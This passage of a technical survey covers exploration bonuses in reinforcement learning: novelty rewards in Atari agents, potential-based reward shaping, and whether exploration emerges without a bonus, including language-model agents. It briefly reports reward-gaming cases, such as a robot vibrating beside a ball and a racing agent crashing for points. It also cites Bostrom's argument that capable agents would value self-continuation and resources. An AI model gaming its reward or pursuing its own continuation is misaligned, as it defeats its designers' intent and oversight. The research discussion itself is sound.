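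Separation clearly helps on games where novelty is a distraction. On *Pong*, a single policy with the bonus always on scored −9.4, while the exploitative policy in the family of 32 scored 19.6, close to the 20.9 of the same algorithm without a bonus. Some interference remained on *Breakout*, where the exploitative policy scored 533, compared with 838 for the algorithm without a bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that what the shared network learns about novelty still interferes, and suggest having the policies share less.

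### The evidence for a reward that stays on

The next table separates the two kinds of novelty. Each figure is an average over three runs of 35 billion frames:

| Agent | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,300 | −3.5 |
| Life-long novelty only | 10,400 | −0.5 |
| Episodic novelty only, one policy | 3,000 | 15,200 |
| Both, one policy | 8,700 | 9,400 |
| Episodic novelty only, 32 policies | 3,000 | 7,700 |
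| Both, 32 policies | 10,400 | 8,400 |
| Average human | 4,800 | 6,500 |

The two games gave opposite results. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, nearly all the improvement came from rewarding life-long novelty. An ordinary random network distillation bonus, which fades, did as well as the full design, and the episodic reward alone was barely better than no bonus. This weakens the claim that a fading bonus is a fundamental flaw.

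*Pitfall!* supports the claim much better. The fading bonus never produced a positive score, while every version in the table with an episodic reward beat the average human. The full agent crossed 14 rooms before it found its first points and visited an average of 46 rooms per episode. Adding life-long novelty to the episodic reward slowed learning. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest three reasons: many rooms look the same, an on-screen timer makes old rooms seem new, and agents with random network distillation tend to linger near danger. The top score of 15,200 varied by 9,400 between runs, so the ranking of the four versions is uncertain, but it is clear that agents with an episodic reward scored points and those with the fading bonus did not.

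Keeping the bonus on also doesn't save engineers from having to choose its size. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tried three values for the largest β in the family:

| Game | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 6,900 | 10,400 | 11,300 |
| *Pitfall!* | 3,300 | 8,400 | 1,300 |
| *Private Eye* | 40,600 | 100,000 | 44,500 |
| *Gravitar* | 14,200 | 14,100 | 13,500 |
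| *Solaris* | 6,400 | 4,900 | 5,500 |
| *Venture* | 2,300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

They chose 0.3 after testing on eight games, including the first three in the table, where it has the best average. On the other three, 0.2 did at least as well. The gap on *Private Eye* is less dramatic than it looks, because an agent with 40,000 points is only two large rewards away from 100,000. Still, a small change in β made a big difference on *Pitfall!*, where 0.2 was too low and 0.5 was too high.

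The right β also depends on how many points a game gives, so a value that suits one task may be wrong for another. Although they want a novelty bonus that lasts, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues would like a coefficient that adapts, and that falls to zero once further exploration no longer improves the exploitative policy. They say this is hard to build because the coefficient would have to adjust as fast as that policy learns.

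### Agent57 and its successor

Never Give Up beat the human benchmark on 51 of the 57 games in the standard Atari collection. Later the same year, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first single method to beat it on all 57. Agent57 keeps the same intrinsic reward, including the cap of 5, and the family of 32 policies. It adds a selector that decides which policy to run in each episode, a wider range of discount factors, and separate networks for estimating future task reward and future novelty reward. The separate networks reduce the interference that limited Never Give Up. On *Surround*, where Never Give Up had played no better than chance, they raised the score to nearly optimal.

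Agent57 beat the benchmark on 51 games within the first 5 billion frames. The last game, *Skiing*, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

The permanent novelty reward explains only part of the result. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also gave the selector to an agent with no intrinsic reward, and that agent beat the benchmark on 54 games. Learning *Skiing* required a very high discount factor because the score arrives only at the end of the run. The permanent novelty reward matters most for a handful of games like *Pitfall!*, but an agent has to succeed at those too to beat the benchmark on every game.

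Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reached the same standard in 390 million frames, about 75 days of play, mostly by making learning faster and more stable. The agent still empties its novelty memory every episode and caps the multiplier at 5, but it has 16 policies instead of 32 and a maximum β of 0.1. The formula for α also leaves out the initial 1, so the multiplier rises above its floor only when the prediction error is more than one standard deviation above average.

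Kapturowski and colleagues ran the test again with actions repeated at random, the condition that had trapped a prediction-error agent between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their agent still beat the benchmark on all 57 games, although its average score fell somewhat. They attribute the drop to the controllable state. When the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent chose, the network that predicts actions is trained on a wrong answer, so it gets worse at identifying what the agent controls.

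### Two other episodic bonuses, E3B and NovelD

Researchers still use episodic bonuses. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) compares two of them, E3B and NovelD, which reset different things.

E3B comes from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022). Like Never Give Up, it turns each observation into a list of numbers, φ, with a network that learns by guessing the agent's actions. It then measures how far φ lies outside the range of what the agent has already seen in this episode:

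bonus = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

The matrix C starts each episode as a small constant λ times the identity matrix, and each observation adds φφᵀ to it. C describes an ellipse that stretches in the directions the agent has already explored, and the bonus is large for states outside it.

Suppose φ has two entries and λ is 0.1. The first time the agent observes (1, 0), the bonus is 1/0.1 = 10. The second time it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and after ten earlier visits it is about 0.1. Observing (0, 1) for the first time still gives a bonus of 10, because the agent has not yet observed anything in that direction. The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of visits, a rate that Kolter and Ng proved too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. That probably matters less here, because the bonus returns to full size in the next episode.

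NovelD pays for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. It takes the prediction error w from random network distillation before and after a step, and pays

bonus = max{w(new state) − a · w(old state), 0}

where a is a constant. The agent gets this only on its first visit to the new state in the current episode. With a at 0.5, a step from a state with an error of 0.2 into one with an error of 1 pays 0.9, and the step back pays nothing. *BeBold* (2020), which uses the same kind of rule, explains the first-visit condition. Without it, an agent could go back and forth across the edge of the explored area and collect the bonus every time.

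In NovelD, the reset clears only the list of states visited in this episode. The network that predicts w keeps everything it has learned. Late in training, when both errors might be 0.01, the same step pays just 0.005, and no reset brings the lost bonus back. The designs in this section therefore differ a great deal in what a state pays when the agent has known it for a long time and meets it for the first time in a new episode:

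| Reward | What the reset clears | What a long-familiar state pays |
|---|---|---|
| Never Give Up | the memory of states in this episode | the full episodic reward, times 1 |
| E3B | the matrix C | the full bonus |
| NovelD | the list of first visits | almost nothing |
| New code in web applications | nothing | nothing |

A bonus with an episodic reset may still run out. Never Give Up and E3B renew the agent's novelty reward in every episode, while NovelD's fades despite its episodic reset.

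Malegaonkar and colleagues gave both bonuses to agents with different kinds of memory and kept the coefficient fixed at 0.03. In one task, the agent must find an invisible path, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. When the E3B bonus was added, the success rate rose only from 14% to 17% for an agent with an LSTM, a common type of memory network, but from 17% to 63% for one with GatedDeltaNet, a newer design. For an agent with no memory, it fell from 6% to almost zero. The bonus led the agents to try more steps, but they could only benefit if they remembered which steps had worked. Neither bonus made a real difference in another task, where agents only had to repeat a sequence the environment had shown them.

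How often the agent received the bonus also mattered. When Malegaonkar and colleagues changed the path task to reward every step of real progress, adding E3B made four of the five agents with memory worse. E3B gives a bonus at every step, so it competed with a task reward that was already guiding the agent well. NovelD gives one only on first visits and interfered much less. Restricting when the agent receives a bonus can therefore protect task performance better than a small coefficient does. But in short single runs on the original path task, raising E3B's coefficient from 0.03 to 0.1 still cut the success rate to zero for both agents tested.

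Malegaonkar and colleagues also point out that neither bonus is potential-based, so there is no guarantee that the best policy for the task stays the best once the bonus is added. Never Give Up includes the policy with β = 0 to address this problem. An agent that has only one policy and keeps E3B on has no such protection.

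## The view that the reward must be rebuilt so that it cannot distort the final policy

A cap or a schedule makes an exploration bonus smaller, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will still learn the right policy. In the maze example, the safe value of β depended on the length of the detour, the discount factor and the size of the exit reward, so an engineer who doesn't know these can't calculate it. Ma's bound gives a guarantee, but it is loose when the discount factor is close to 1.

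*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can lower the bonus's coefficient until the bad behaviour disappears, but that this may make the bonus less useful and isn't guaranteed to work in general. A schedule that ends at zero removes the distortion only by removing the bonus. On the stricter view, engineers should keep the bonus but change its form so that, however large it is, it can't alter which policy is best.

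### Rewards that cancel out

Extra rewards meant to help a program learn have a long record of backfiring. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal, and it rode in small circles without ever arriving.

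Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The engineer gives every state a score, called its potential and written Φ, and the extra reward is the change in that score:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This is potential-based shaping. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a building has a hall that scores 2, a corridor that scores 5 and a doorway that scores 10. The score drops to 0 when the episode ends. One agent walks from the hall through the corridor to the doorway and finishes there. Another waits in the hall for a step, then walks to the corridor and finishes there.

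| Step | Discount | Direct route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Discounted total | | −2 | −2 |

Both totals equal the negative of the starting state's score. The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering, so the extra rewards can't make one route better than another. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would change both totals to −2,000 and still favour neither route. Going in circles also no longer produces a net gain, because a step from the hall to the corridor adds 2.5 and the step back subtracts 3.2.

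In 2017, Marek Grześ added the drop to 0 at the end as a correction. Without it, the agent would keep the discounted score of its last state and so have a reason to finish in a state with a high score.

The extra rewards can still speed up learning, because the direct route gives the agent 2.5 and then 4 before it has earned anything from the task. These rewards guide the agent early on and are later subtracted from its total.

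### From the current state to the whole history

Novelty doesn't fit this formula as it stands, because a room's novelty depends on what the agent has done before. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this problem and notes that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that stays fixed throughout training, whereas novelty bonuses change as the agent learns.

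Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, solve it by redefining the agent's situation as its current state plus everything it has observed so far. (BAMDP stands for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model of learning in which what the agent knows is part of the state.) The potential can then depend on the whole history, h:

F = γφ(history now) − φ(history one step ago)

The potential φ could be the number of different states the agent has ever visited. Engineers can rewrite almost any bonus this way by using the quantity it measures as the potential.

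Lidayan and colleagues first prove that the potentials cancel over a whole lifetime of learning, as in the table, so the best way of learning with the extra reward is also the best way without it. They also prove the converse, that any extra reward that doesn't have this form will favour a worse way of learning in some environment.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a two-armed bandit, a game like a slot machine with two arms. One arm, chosen at random, paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the player had ten pulls. A neural network was trained over many such games, so it learned a strategy for exploring. Early in training, its strategies switched arms too much, so they set the potential to the number of times the player had pulled whichever arm paid out first. Over ten runs, training with this potential found good strategies sooner and still converged on the best one.

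When the same pull count served directly as the reward, training settled on a strategy of staying with the first arm that yielded any points. The reward for staying grows with every pull, while the better arm never yields more than one point per pull. If the first pull yields a point, there is a one in ten chance that it came from the bad arm. If it did, staying with that arm for the other nine pulls loses 7.2 points on average.

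### Potentials that never fall and have a ceiling

Ordinary training doesn't choose a way of learning for a whole lifetime. It looks for a policy that does well in each episode, and the history carries over from one episode to the next. The potentials then don't cancel completely. For an episode that starts at training step t and lasts N steps, the return with the bonus is

G − φ(h at step t) + γᴺ · φ(h at step t + N)

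where G is the return from the task alone. The agent can't change the middle term, because the episode has only just begun. But it can raise the last term by making discoveries along the way, and it may give up some task reward to do so.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that this temptation dies out if the potential never decreases and can't exceed some fixed maximum. After some point in training, any policy that is best for the task reward plus the bonus is almost the best for the task alone. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a training step H such that, for all t > H,

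E[G under π′ₜ] > E[G under π\*] − ε

Here E is the expected value, π′ₜ is a policy that maximizes the task reward plus the bonus at step t, and π\* is a best policy for the task. The smaller the ε an engineer chooses, the later H may be.

Because the potential never falls and has a ceiling, it must level off. There is therefore a last time at which it rises by ε or more, and H comes after that. From then on, the policy the agent follows can gain less than ε by raising the potential, so it can't be worth giving up ε or more of task reward to raise it further.

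The potential needs a ceiling because otherwise a television with endless new channels could raise it in every episode. It also must never fall, or the agent could lower it and raise it again. Prediction error, for example, rises when the agent looks at static and falls when it looks away.

Such a potential comes much closer to satiation than the novelty rewards described so far, because further discoveries add almost nothing once it is near its ceiling.

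The theorem doesn't determine when H comes. If the potential counts 100 things, it can rise by a full point at most 100 times, but the last rise might come a million steps after the one before it, or after training has ended. The theorem doesn't constrain what the agent does before H. It also doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy, only that the bonus won't make a much worse one look best. And it assumes that all episodes are the same length. If an episode ends early, the agent must receive the rest of the shaping reward all at once when it ends.

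### Levers, a car and a television

In the simplest test of this theorem, an agent could pull any of 100 levers. One gave a reward of 10 and the rest gave nothing. Lidayan and colleagues used the number of different levers tried as the potential, with γ at 0.9. After ten levers, the bonus is 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1 for a new lever and 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for an old one, so it favours new levers by 0.9. Once the agent has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 for every pull and favours no lever.

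They compared this with an entropy bonus equal to ten times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the last ten pulls, running each version 32 times. With the lever count, the agent tried more levers than an agent with no bonus and then settled on pulling the right one every time. With the entropy bonus, it kept switching between the right lever and others.

It is easy to see why. Measured with natural logarithms, pulling another lever once in every ten pulls earns 9 points per step from the task and about 3.3 from the bonus, compared with 10 for always pulling the right lever. Cycling through ten different levers would earn about 24 per step, of which only 1 comes from the task. (The paper's appendix prints the entropy bonus with a minus sign, which would punish variety, but the agent's behaviour fits the positive sign in the main text.)

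By the same arithmetic, a multiplier below about 3 would have been harmless. So a small coefficient can protect the task too, but unlike the lever count, it depends on the engineer knowing what counts as small.

The second test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on one side. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to build momentum by first climbing the opposite slope. Each step costs 1 point, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three extra rewards, with ten runs of each:

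| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley | climbed further early on, then learned to avoid the flag |
| Change in that distance (ordinary potential-based shaping) | kept the right policy but didn't speed up learning |
| Change in the greatest distance so far, smoothed | learned to reach the flag sooner and kept the right policy |

The first reward was four times the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. At 0.25 units, it cancels the penalty for each step, and any further up the car gains more than it loses. Reaching the flag ends the episode and stops these gains, so the car has a reason to avoid it. Lidayan and colleagues note that this failure depends on the size of the reward.

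The second reward probably failed to help because the car has to roll back down to build momentum, and the shaping penalizes it for doing so. Shaping based on the greatest distance so far penalizes rolling back much less, because that distance never decreases. The distance is also bounded, because the track has a limited width.

In a third test, Lidayan and colleagues rebuilt a curiosity bonus that suffers from the noisy-television problem. The world was a row of eight states with a reward at the far end and a television near the start that moved the agent at random between two states. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost nothing from the task. The researchers replaced this bonus with two potentials, the error of a fixed model on the current state and the best accuracy that the agent's learned model had reached so far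 on a fixed set of transitions. Over 20 runs, the rebuilt bonus helped the agent find the reward sooner, and the agent didn't get stuck at the television.

They suggest refreshing the fixed model and the set of transitions from time to time to keep exploration from stagnating. But each new set gives the agent more accuracy to gain, which postpones H. If engineers refresh them indefinitely, the guarantee may never take effect.

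These are all small worlds, and none is a hard game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, so they are better evidence for the theorem than for the method's usefulness in practice.

### Taking the bonus back at the end of the episode

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues have a rival solution, which pays the bonus as usual and then subtracts all of it at the last step. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9 and the agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first two. At the last step, it loses

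1/0.9² + 1/0.9 = 2.35

Discounted back to the start, that deduction is worth 1.9, the same as the two bonuses. An episodic reset, by contrast, erases the record of what the agent has seen but does not deduct the bonuses it earned.

The proof's only assumption about the bonus is that its value at each step doesn't depend on later actions. Bonuses based on visit counts or random network distillation meet this condition. The amount still to be offset at any moment then depends only on the past, so the agent's current choice can't change it.

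As a side effect, the last step carries a large penalty. The agent may learn that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, even though these are often the most promising to explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that bonuses and deductions both average zero.

They tried both versions on a small maze with a key and a locked door, using a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a place in the episode. The table shows how many steps training took to converge and how long the agent then needed to reach the goal, with a limit of 640 steps per episode:

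| Agent | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million; 37.3 steps | 6.07 million; 62.0 steps |
| Cancelled bonus with averaging | 1.67 million; 36.4 steps | 1.26 million; 51.2 steps |
| Cancelled bonus without averaging | 2.29 million; 37.1 steps | never; about 635 steps |
| No bonus | 2.95 million; 35.9 steps | never; about 635 steps |

When the bonus was large enough to distort the policy often, cancelling it with averaging made training almost five times faster and shortened the final route. When the bonus was small, the ordinary version learned fastest. The two columns also use different discount factors. Since α doesn't affect the agent with no bonus, that agent's failure in the second column must be due to the discount factor or to chance.

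Lidayan and colleagues object to the cancellation itself. They argue that if the potential measures information, resetting it at the end of each episode is a mistake, because what the agent has observed is still useful in the next episode.

The objection is right about information, but the cancellation gives a stronger guarantee because it leaves the best policy unchanged from the first episode, without waiting for H. The drawback is that discovery never earns any net reward, so an agent that could foresee the deduction would have no reason to chase the bonus. Forbes and colleagues consider it an advantage that a deduction at the very end is hard for the agent to learn about. They suspect that in the small-bonus test the agent learned too early that the bonus was worthless, which slowed it down.

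Lidayan and colleagues' version has a milder form of the same problem. In a 200-step episode with γ at 0.99, an agent that raises the potential by 1 gains only about 0.13 after later penalties are subtracted. Both methods therefore depend to some extent on the agent learning from immediate rewards before it learns about delayed penalties.

### What went wrong on *Montezuma's Revenge*

A year later, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, gave end-of-episode cancellation a harder test by applying it to random network distillation on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent never scored a point, with or without averaging. They ran each version only once, but the failure has a clear explanation.

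The deduction has to make up for discounting, so it grows exponentially with episode length. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 100-step episode requires a deduction of about 2.7 at the end. After 1,000 steps the deduction is about 23,000, and after 2,000 it is more than 500 million. Penalties of this kind outweighed everything else, and the agent almost immediately stopped varying its actions.

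The other Forbes paper from 2024 had already described a more flexible version, which takes each bonus back after a fixed delay. With no delay the bonus vanishes, and with a long enough delay the method is the same as cancelling the bonus at the end of the episode. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a delay of one step worked best, but it still scored significantly worse than the ordinary bonus it was meant to improve.

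Forbes, Wang and colleagues also tried a linear decay schedule that reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. They finished below agents with a permanent bonus, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). On this game, all three methods that in theory protect the best policy did worse in practice than leaving the distorting bonus unchanged.

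Their new method corrects the bonus one action at a time, using running estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action looks worse for the task than the policy's average but the bonus would make it attractive anyway, the method cuts the bonus until it doesn't. Suppose an action is worth 1 point less than average for the task and 3 points more in bonus. The method cuts the bonus by slightly more than 2, which leaves the action just below average. If an action is at least as good for the task as average, the method raises the bonus if necessary so that the action isn't passed over.

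An action can keep a larger bonus than its alternatives without distorting the final policy, as long as the bonus doesn't reverse how the actions rank on the task. The bonus doesn't have to cancel out or ever end, and the task doesn't have to be divided into episodes.

All three variants tested beat the earlier protective methods, with 20 runs of each, but only one did significantly better than the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038). That variant left the bonus unchanged at first and phased in the correction, because the estimates are poor early in training. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training settles on a policy that no small change would improve. An agent lacks accurate estimates of task reward before it has scored, so in practice the protection takes effect late here too.

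### Only as safe as the task reward

All these proofs use the best policy for the task reward as their standard, so the agent is only as safe as that reward. Lidayan and colleagues mention a racing game in which an agent learned to crash repeatedly because that earned the most points, although its designers wanted it to win. If the points are the task reward, crashing is the best policy, and a perfectly shaped curiosity bonus will preserve it.

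The same goes for anything the task reward leaves out. If a delivery robot earns a reward only for parcels, looking into private rooms on the way doesn't reduce its reward as long as the parcels arrive on time. A bonus that cancels exactly gives it no reason either way. Under the theorem with a margin of ε, the bonus can still decide between two routes that are equally or almost equally good for the task. Even if ε is a tiny amount of reward, it could allow conduct that matters a great deal to the people in those rooms.

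Rebuilding the reward also affects only the exploration that the bonus causes. When gathering information helps the agent earn more from the task, the best policy for the task already includes exploring, and these proofs show that rebuilding the reward preserves that exploration too.

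## The view that exploration returns because information is useful

Setting β to zero removes the reward for novelty, but an agent can still have a reason to explore. Suppose it knows a route to its goal that earns 5 points per episode and passes a corridor it has never entered. The corridor has a one in five chance of being a shortcut worth 10 points per episode. Otherwise it is a dead end, and the agent earns nothing in the episode when it tries it.

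Trying the corridor earns an average of 2 points instead of 5, a loss of 3. But it also has a one in five chance of adding 5 points to every later episode, an average gain of 1 point per later episode. If more than three episodes remain after this one, an agent that maximizes only task reward should try the corridor. This is instrumental exploration, which means gathering information because it helps to obtain some other reward. It doesn't depend on a bonus that engineers could shrink or cap, and shaped rewards don't remove it.

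### What information is worth

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard definition of the value of a piece of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. If someone told the agent what was in the corridor, it would average 6 points per later episode instead of 5, so the information is worth 1 point per later episode.

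On this definition, information that could never change a decision has no value. An agent that understood a noisy television would ignore it, since no frame of static could affect what the agent does next. The agent in the example also has no reason to enter the dead end twice, but a count bonus would still give it 0.71β for the second visit.

Bostrom uses the idea in a larger argument about hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. He argues that such machines could have almost any final goal, but that many of them would pursue the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples include staying in existence, acquiring resources and becoming better at reasoning, and he writes that agents "will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information".

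Bostrom says "many kinds" because there are exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to know much itself. Information may also not be useful enough to justify acquiring or storing it. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

### Curious behaviour without a curiosity drive

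Bostrom avoids calling these intermediate goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but it would be odd to say they have a drive to do it.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes much the same distinction in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates three things that people call curiosity:

- something people enjoy and value for its own sake
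- a drive that evolution used to produce certain useful behaviours
- the behaviours themselves, which help in working out how the world operates

An AI that achieves difficult things probably has to notice when something surprises it and keep investigating until it has an explanation. But it could do this because it has worked out that explanations are useful, just as it could avoid walking in front of trucks without fearing death. Soares argues against people who assume that a capable AI must share the human love of discovery. He doesn't claim that an AI will definitely lack anything like a human drive.

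His argument isn't about exploration bonuses, but it applies to them because a bonus is an engineered version of the drive. If the behaviours can exist without the drive, an engineer who removes the bonus can't assume that the behaviours will disappear too.

### How an agent gets that far

One commenter on Soares's post replied that powerful AI systems will have curiosity drives unless developers work quite hard to leave them out. A superintelligent system could use planning to produce curious behaviour, the commenter wrote, "but how do you get there?" A curiosity drive adds to the reward signal and lets a system improve by playing freely.

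Instrumental exploration needs some prior knowledge of what is worth finding out, and a bonus is one way to acquire it. The Atari results support this. On *Pitfall!*, the Never Give Up agents scored only with an episodic bonus, although information about the treasure's location would have been just as useful without one. An agent that has never scored cannot learn that such information is useful.

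However, this reply is about how a system becomes capable, while Soares's point is about what a capable system does, so both could be right. A bonus might be necessary early in training, and by the time a schedule removes it, the agent might know enough to explore because exploring helps with the task.

Another commenter argued that "Reward is Enough", meaning that a system will learn to be curious if curiosity raises its reward and otherwise won't. Curiosity raises reward only if the environment contains something new to learn and the agent can remember it, use it, and keep acting long enough to gain more reward than it gave up by exploring.

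The same commenter described a fleet of robots that pool all their experience. Each robot could commit to one guess about the world and act on it until the robot succeeded or broke, while the shared model learned from the results. No single robot would look curious, although the fleet would be exploring efficiently. If that is right, limiting each robot's curiosity would do little to limit what the fleet finds out.

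### A language model trained only on task reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether exploration can appear without any bonus. They proposed three conditions: the environment must repeat, so that information gathered early stays useful; the agent must remember earlier episodes; and training must credit actions for rewards that arrive in later episodes.

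Their agent was a small pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further to estimate how much reward each action would bring. It took the action with the highest estimate. Its memory was its context window, which held the most recent actions, observations and rewards as short units of text called tokens.

The first task was a bandit with three arms, each of which gave a reward with a fixed probability that the agent had to discover. The second was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in it, where the agent received a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. After each episode, there was a 1/n chance that the program would replace the bandit or grid with a new one, so the agent had an average of n episodes to use what it learned. Rentschler and Roberts call each run of episodes on the same bandit or grid a block.

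They compared the bandit agent with Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. It keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each arm, draws one value at random from each range and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Arms it knows little about have wide ranges, so they sometimes come out on top and get tried. The scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a player who already knows the answer gets 1:

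| Average episodes per block | Bandit, language model | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

With 30 episodes per block, the language model beat Thompson sampling without any reward for exploring. Rentschler and Roberts expected this because Thompson sampling is designed to do well in the long run, and these runs were short. With one episode per block, the model's score could not be distinguished from random, given its margin of error of 0.130.

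Shrinking the agent's memory had a similar effect, shown here for blocks of 30 episodes on average:

| Context window (tokens) | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The bandit agent still worked with a fairly short memory but failed completely with a memory of 32 tokens. Frozen Lake episodes take up more tokens, so performance there collapsed at a much longer memory length.

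### Reward as a measure of exploration

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when either the repetition or the memory is missing. Their evidence is mostly the score, which they call the best measure of exploratory behaviour, but it can't quite support that conclusion. If every episode brings a new bandit, nothing the agent learns is useful, so it will score about 0 whether it explores or not. The same is true of an agent that forgets each result almost immediately. The low scores show that these agents couldn't benefit from information, but the agents may still have been looking for it.

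Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent on recordings of random play that had already tried every arm and many parts of the grids. This worked because the tasks were small. Random play on *Pitfall!* would have produced recordings with hardly any rewards, and the agent would again have had trouble getting started.

In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts removed all credit for later episodes, so the agent learned to value only the immediate reward. Such an agent has no reason to give up immediate reward for information, yet on the bandit it did about as well as before and still seemed to explore.

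They suggest that the model was accidentally doing something close to Thompson sampling. A language model's outputs vary with the details of its context, so its estimate for an arm it knows little about may act like a random draw from the plausible values. They say this mechanism isn't theoretically established. If this explanation is right, the agent explored without a bonus mainly because its estimates were noisy, which makes the bandit result weaker evidence that exploration returns because information is useful.

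The Frozen Lake result is better evidence. Removing credit for later episodes cut the score from 0.670 to 0.408, which suggests that some of the agent's exploration depended on the rewards it would lead to. Reaching the goal takes several correct moves in a row, and random actions are less likely to produce them than a purposeful search.

### When the exploring stops

If an agent explores only because information is useful, it should stop when it knows enough. Rentschler and Roberts ran the bandit agent many times on the same bandit and measured the entropy of its choices, meaning how much they varied from run to run. The entropy started high and fell as the agent gained experience.

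The instrumental view predicts this result, but the agent in that test was the short-sighted one. Each run also started with a different record of random play in its context. The agent's first choices could have differed between runs just because the records did, and its later choices would have become more alike as it gathered real evidence about the arms. The result fits an agent that explores and then stops, but it doesn't establish that the agent was exploring on purpose.

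On Frozen Lake, Rentschler and Roberts counted where the agent spent its time over ten trials on one grid. In the first three episodes, about 9% of its steps were in holes, and it never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, about 0.2% of its steps were in holes and about 2% were at the goal. The agent had clearly learned from its mistakes. But it spent 85% of its early steps on the starting square and the square below, so it is less clear that it began with a wide search, as Rentschler and Roberts say it did. They acknowledge that it sometimes wasted time walking into walls.

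In some trials, the agent found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring. It may have stopped too soon, since a faster route would have earned more. Someone worried about endless curiosity might still be reassured that it stopped.

### Learning to explore across attempts

Newer experiments use harder tasks. They belong to meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4-billion-parameter language model up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong and tried again from the same starting point. Training credited each action in the first attempt with

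G = (reward in attempt 1) + δ · (reward in attempt 2) + δ² · (reward in attempt 3)

counting only rewards that came after the action. The factor δ was usually 0.6, so success on the third attempt counted for 36% of its value. There was no bonus for novelty.

The table compares this with the best agent trained on single attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop simulates online shopping. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts:

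| Task and training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper, across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop, across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the agent trained across attempts did worse at first and much better later, as one would expect if it was giving up some early success to gain information. In Sokoban, the player can see the whole board, so there is less to discover. Part of the gain there came from the written reflections. When the agent could see its earlier attempts but no reflections, it solved 34.8% of the puzzles within three attempts, fewer than the agent trained on single attempts.

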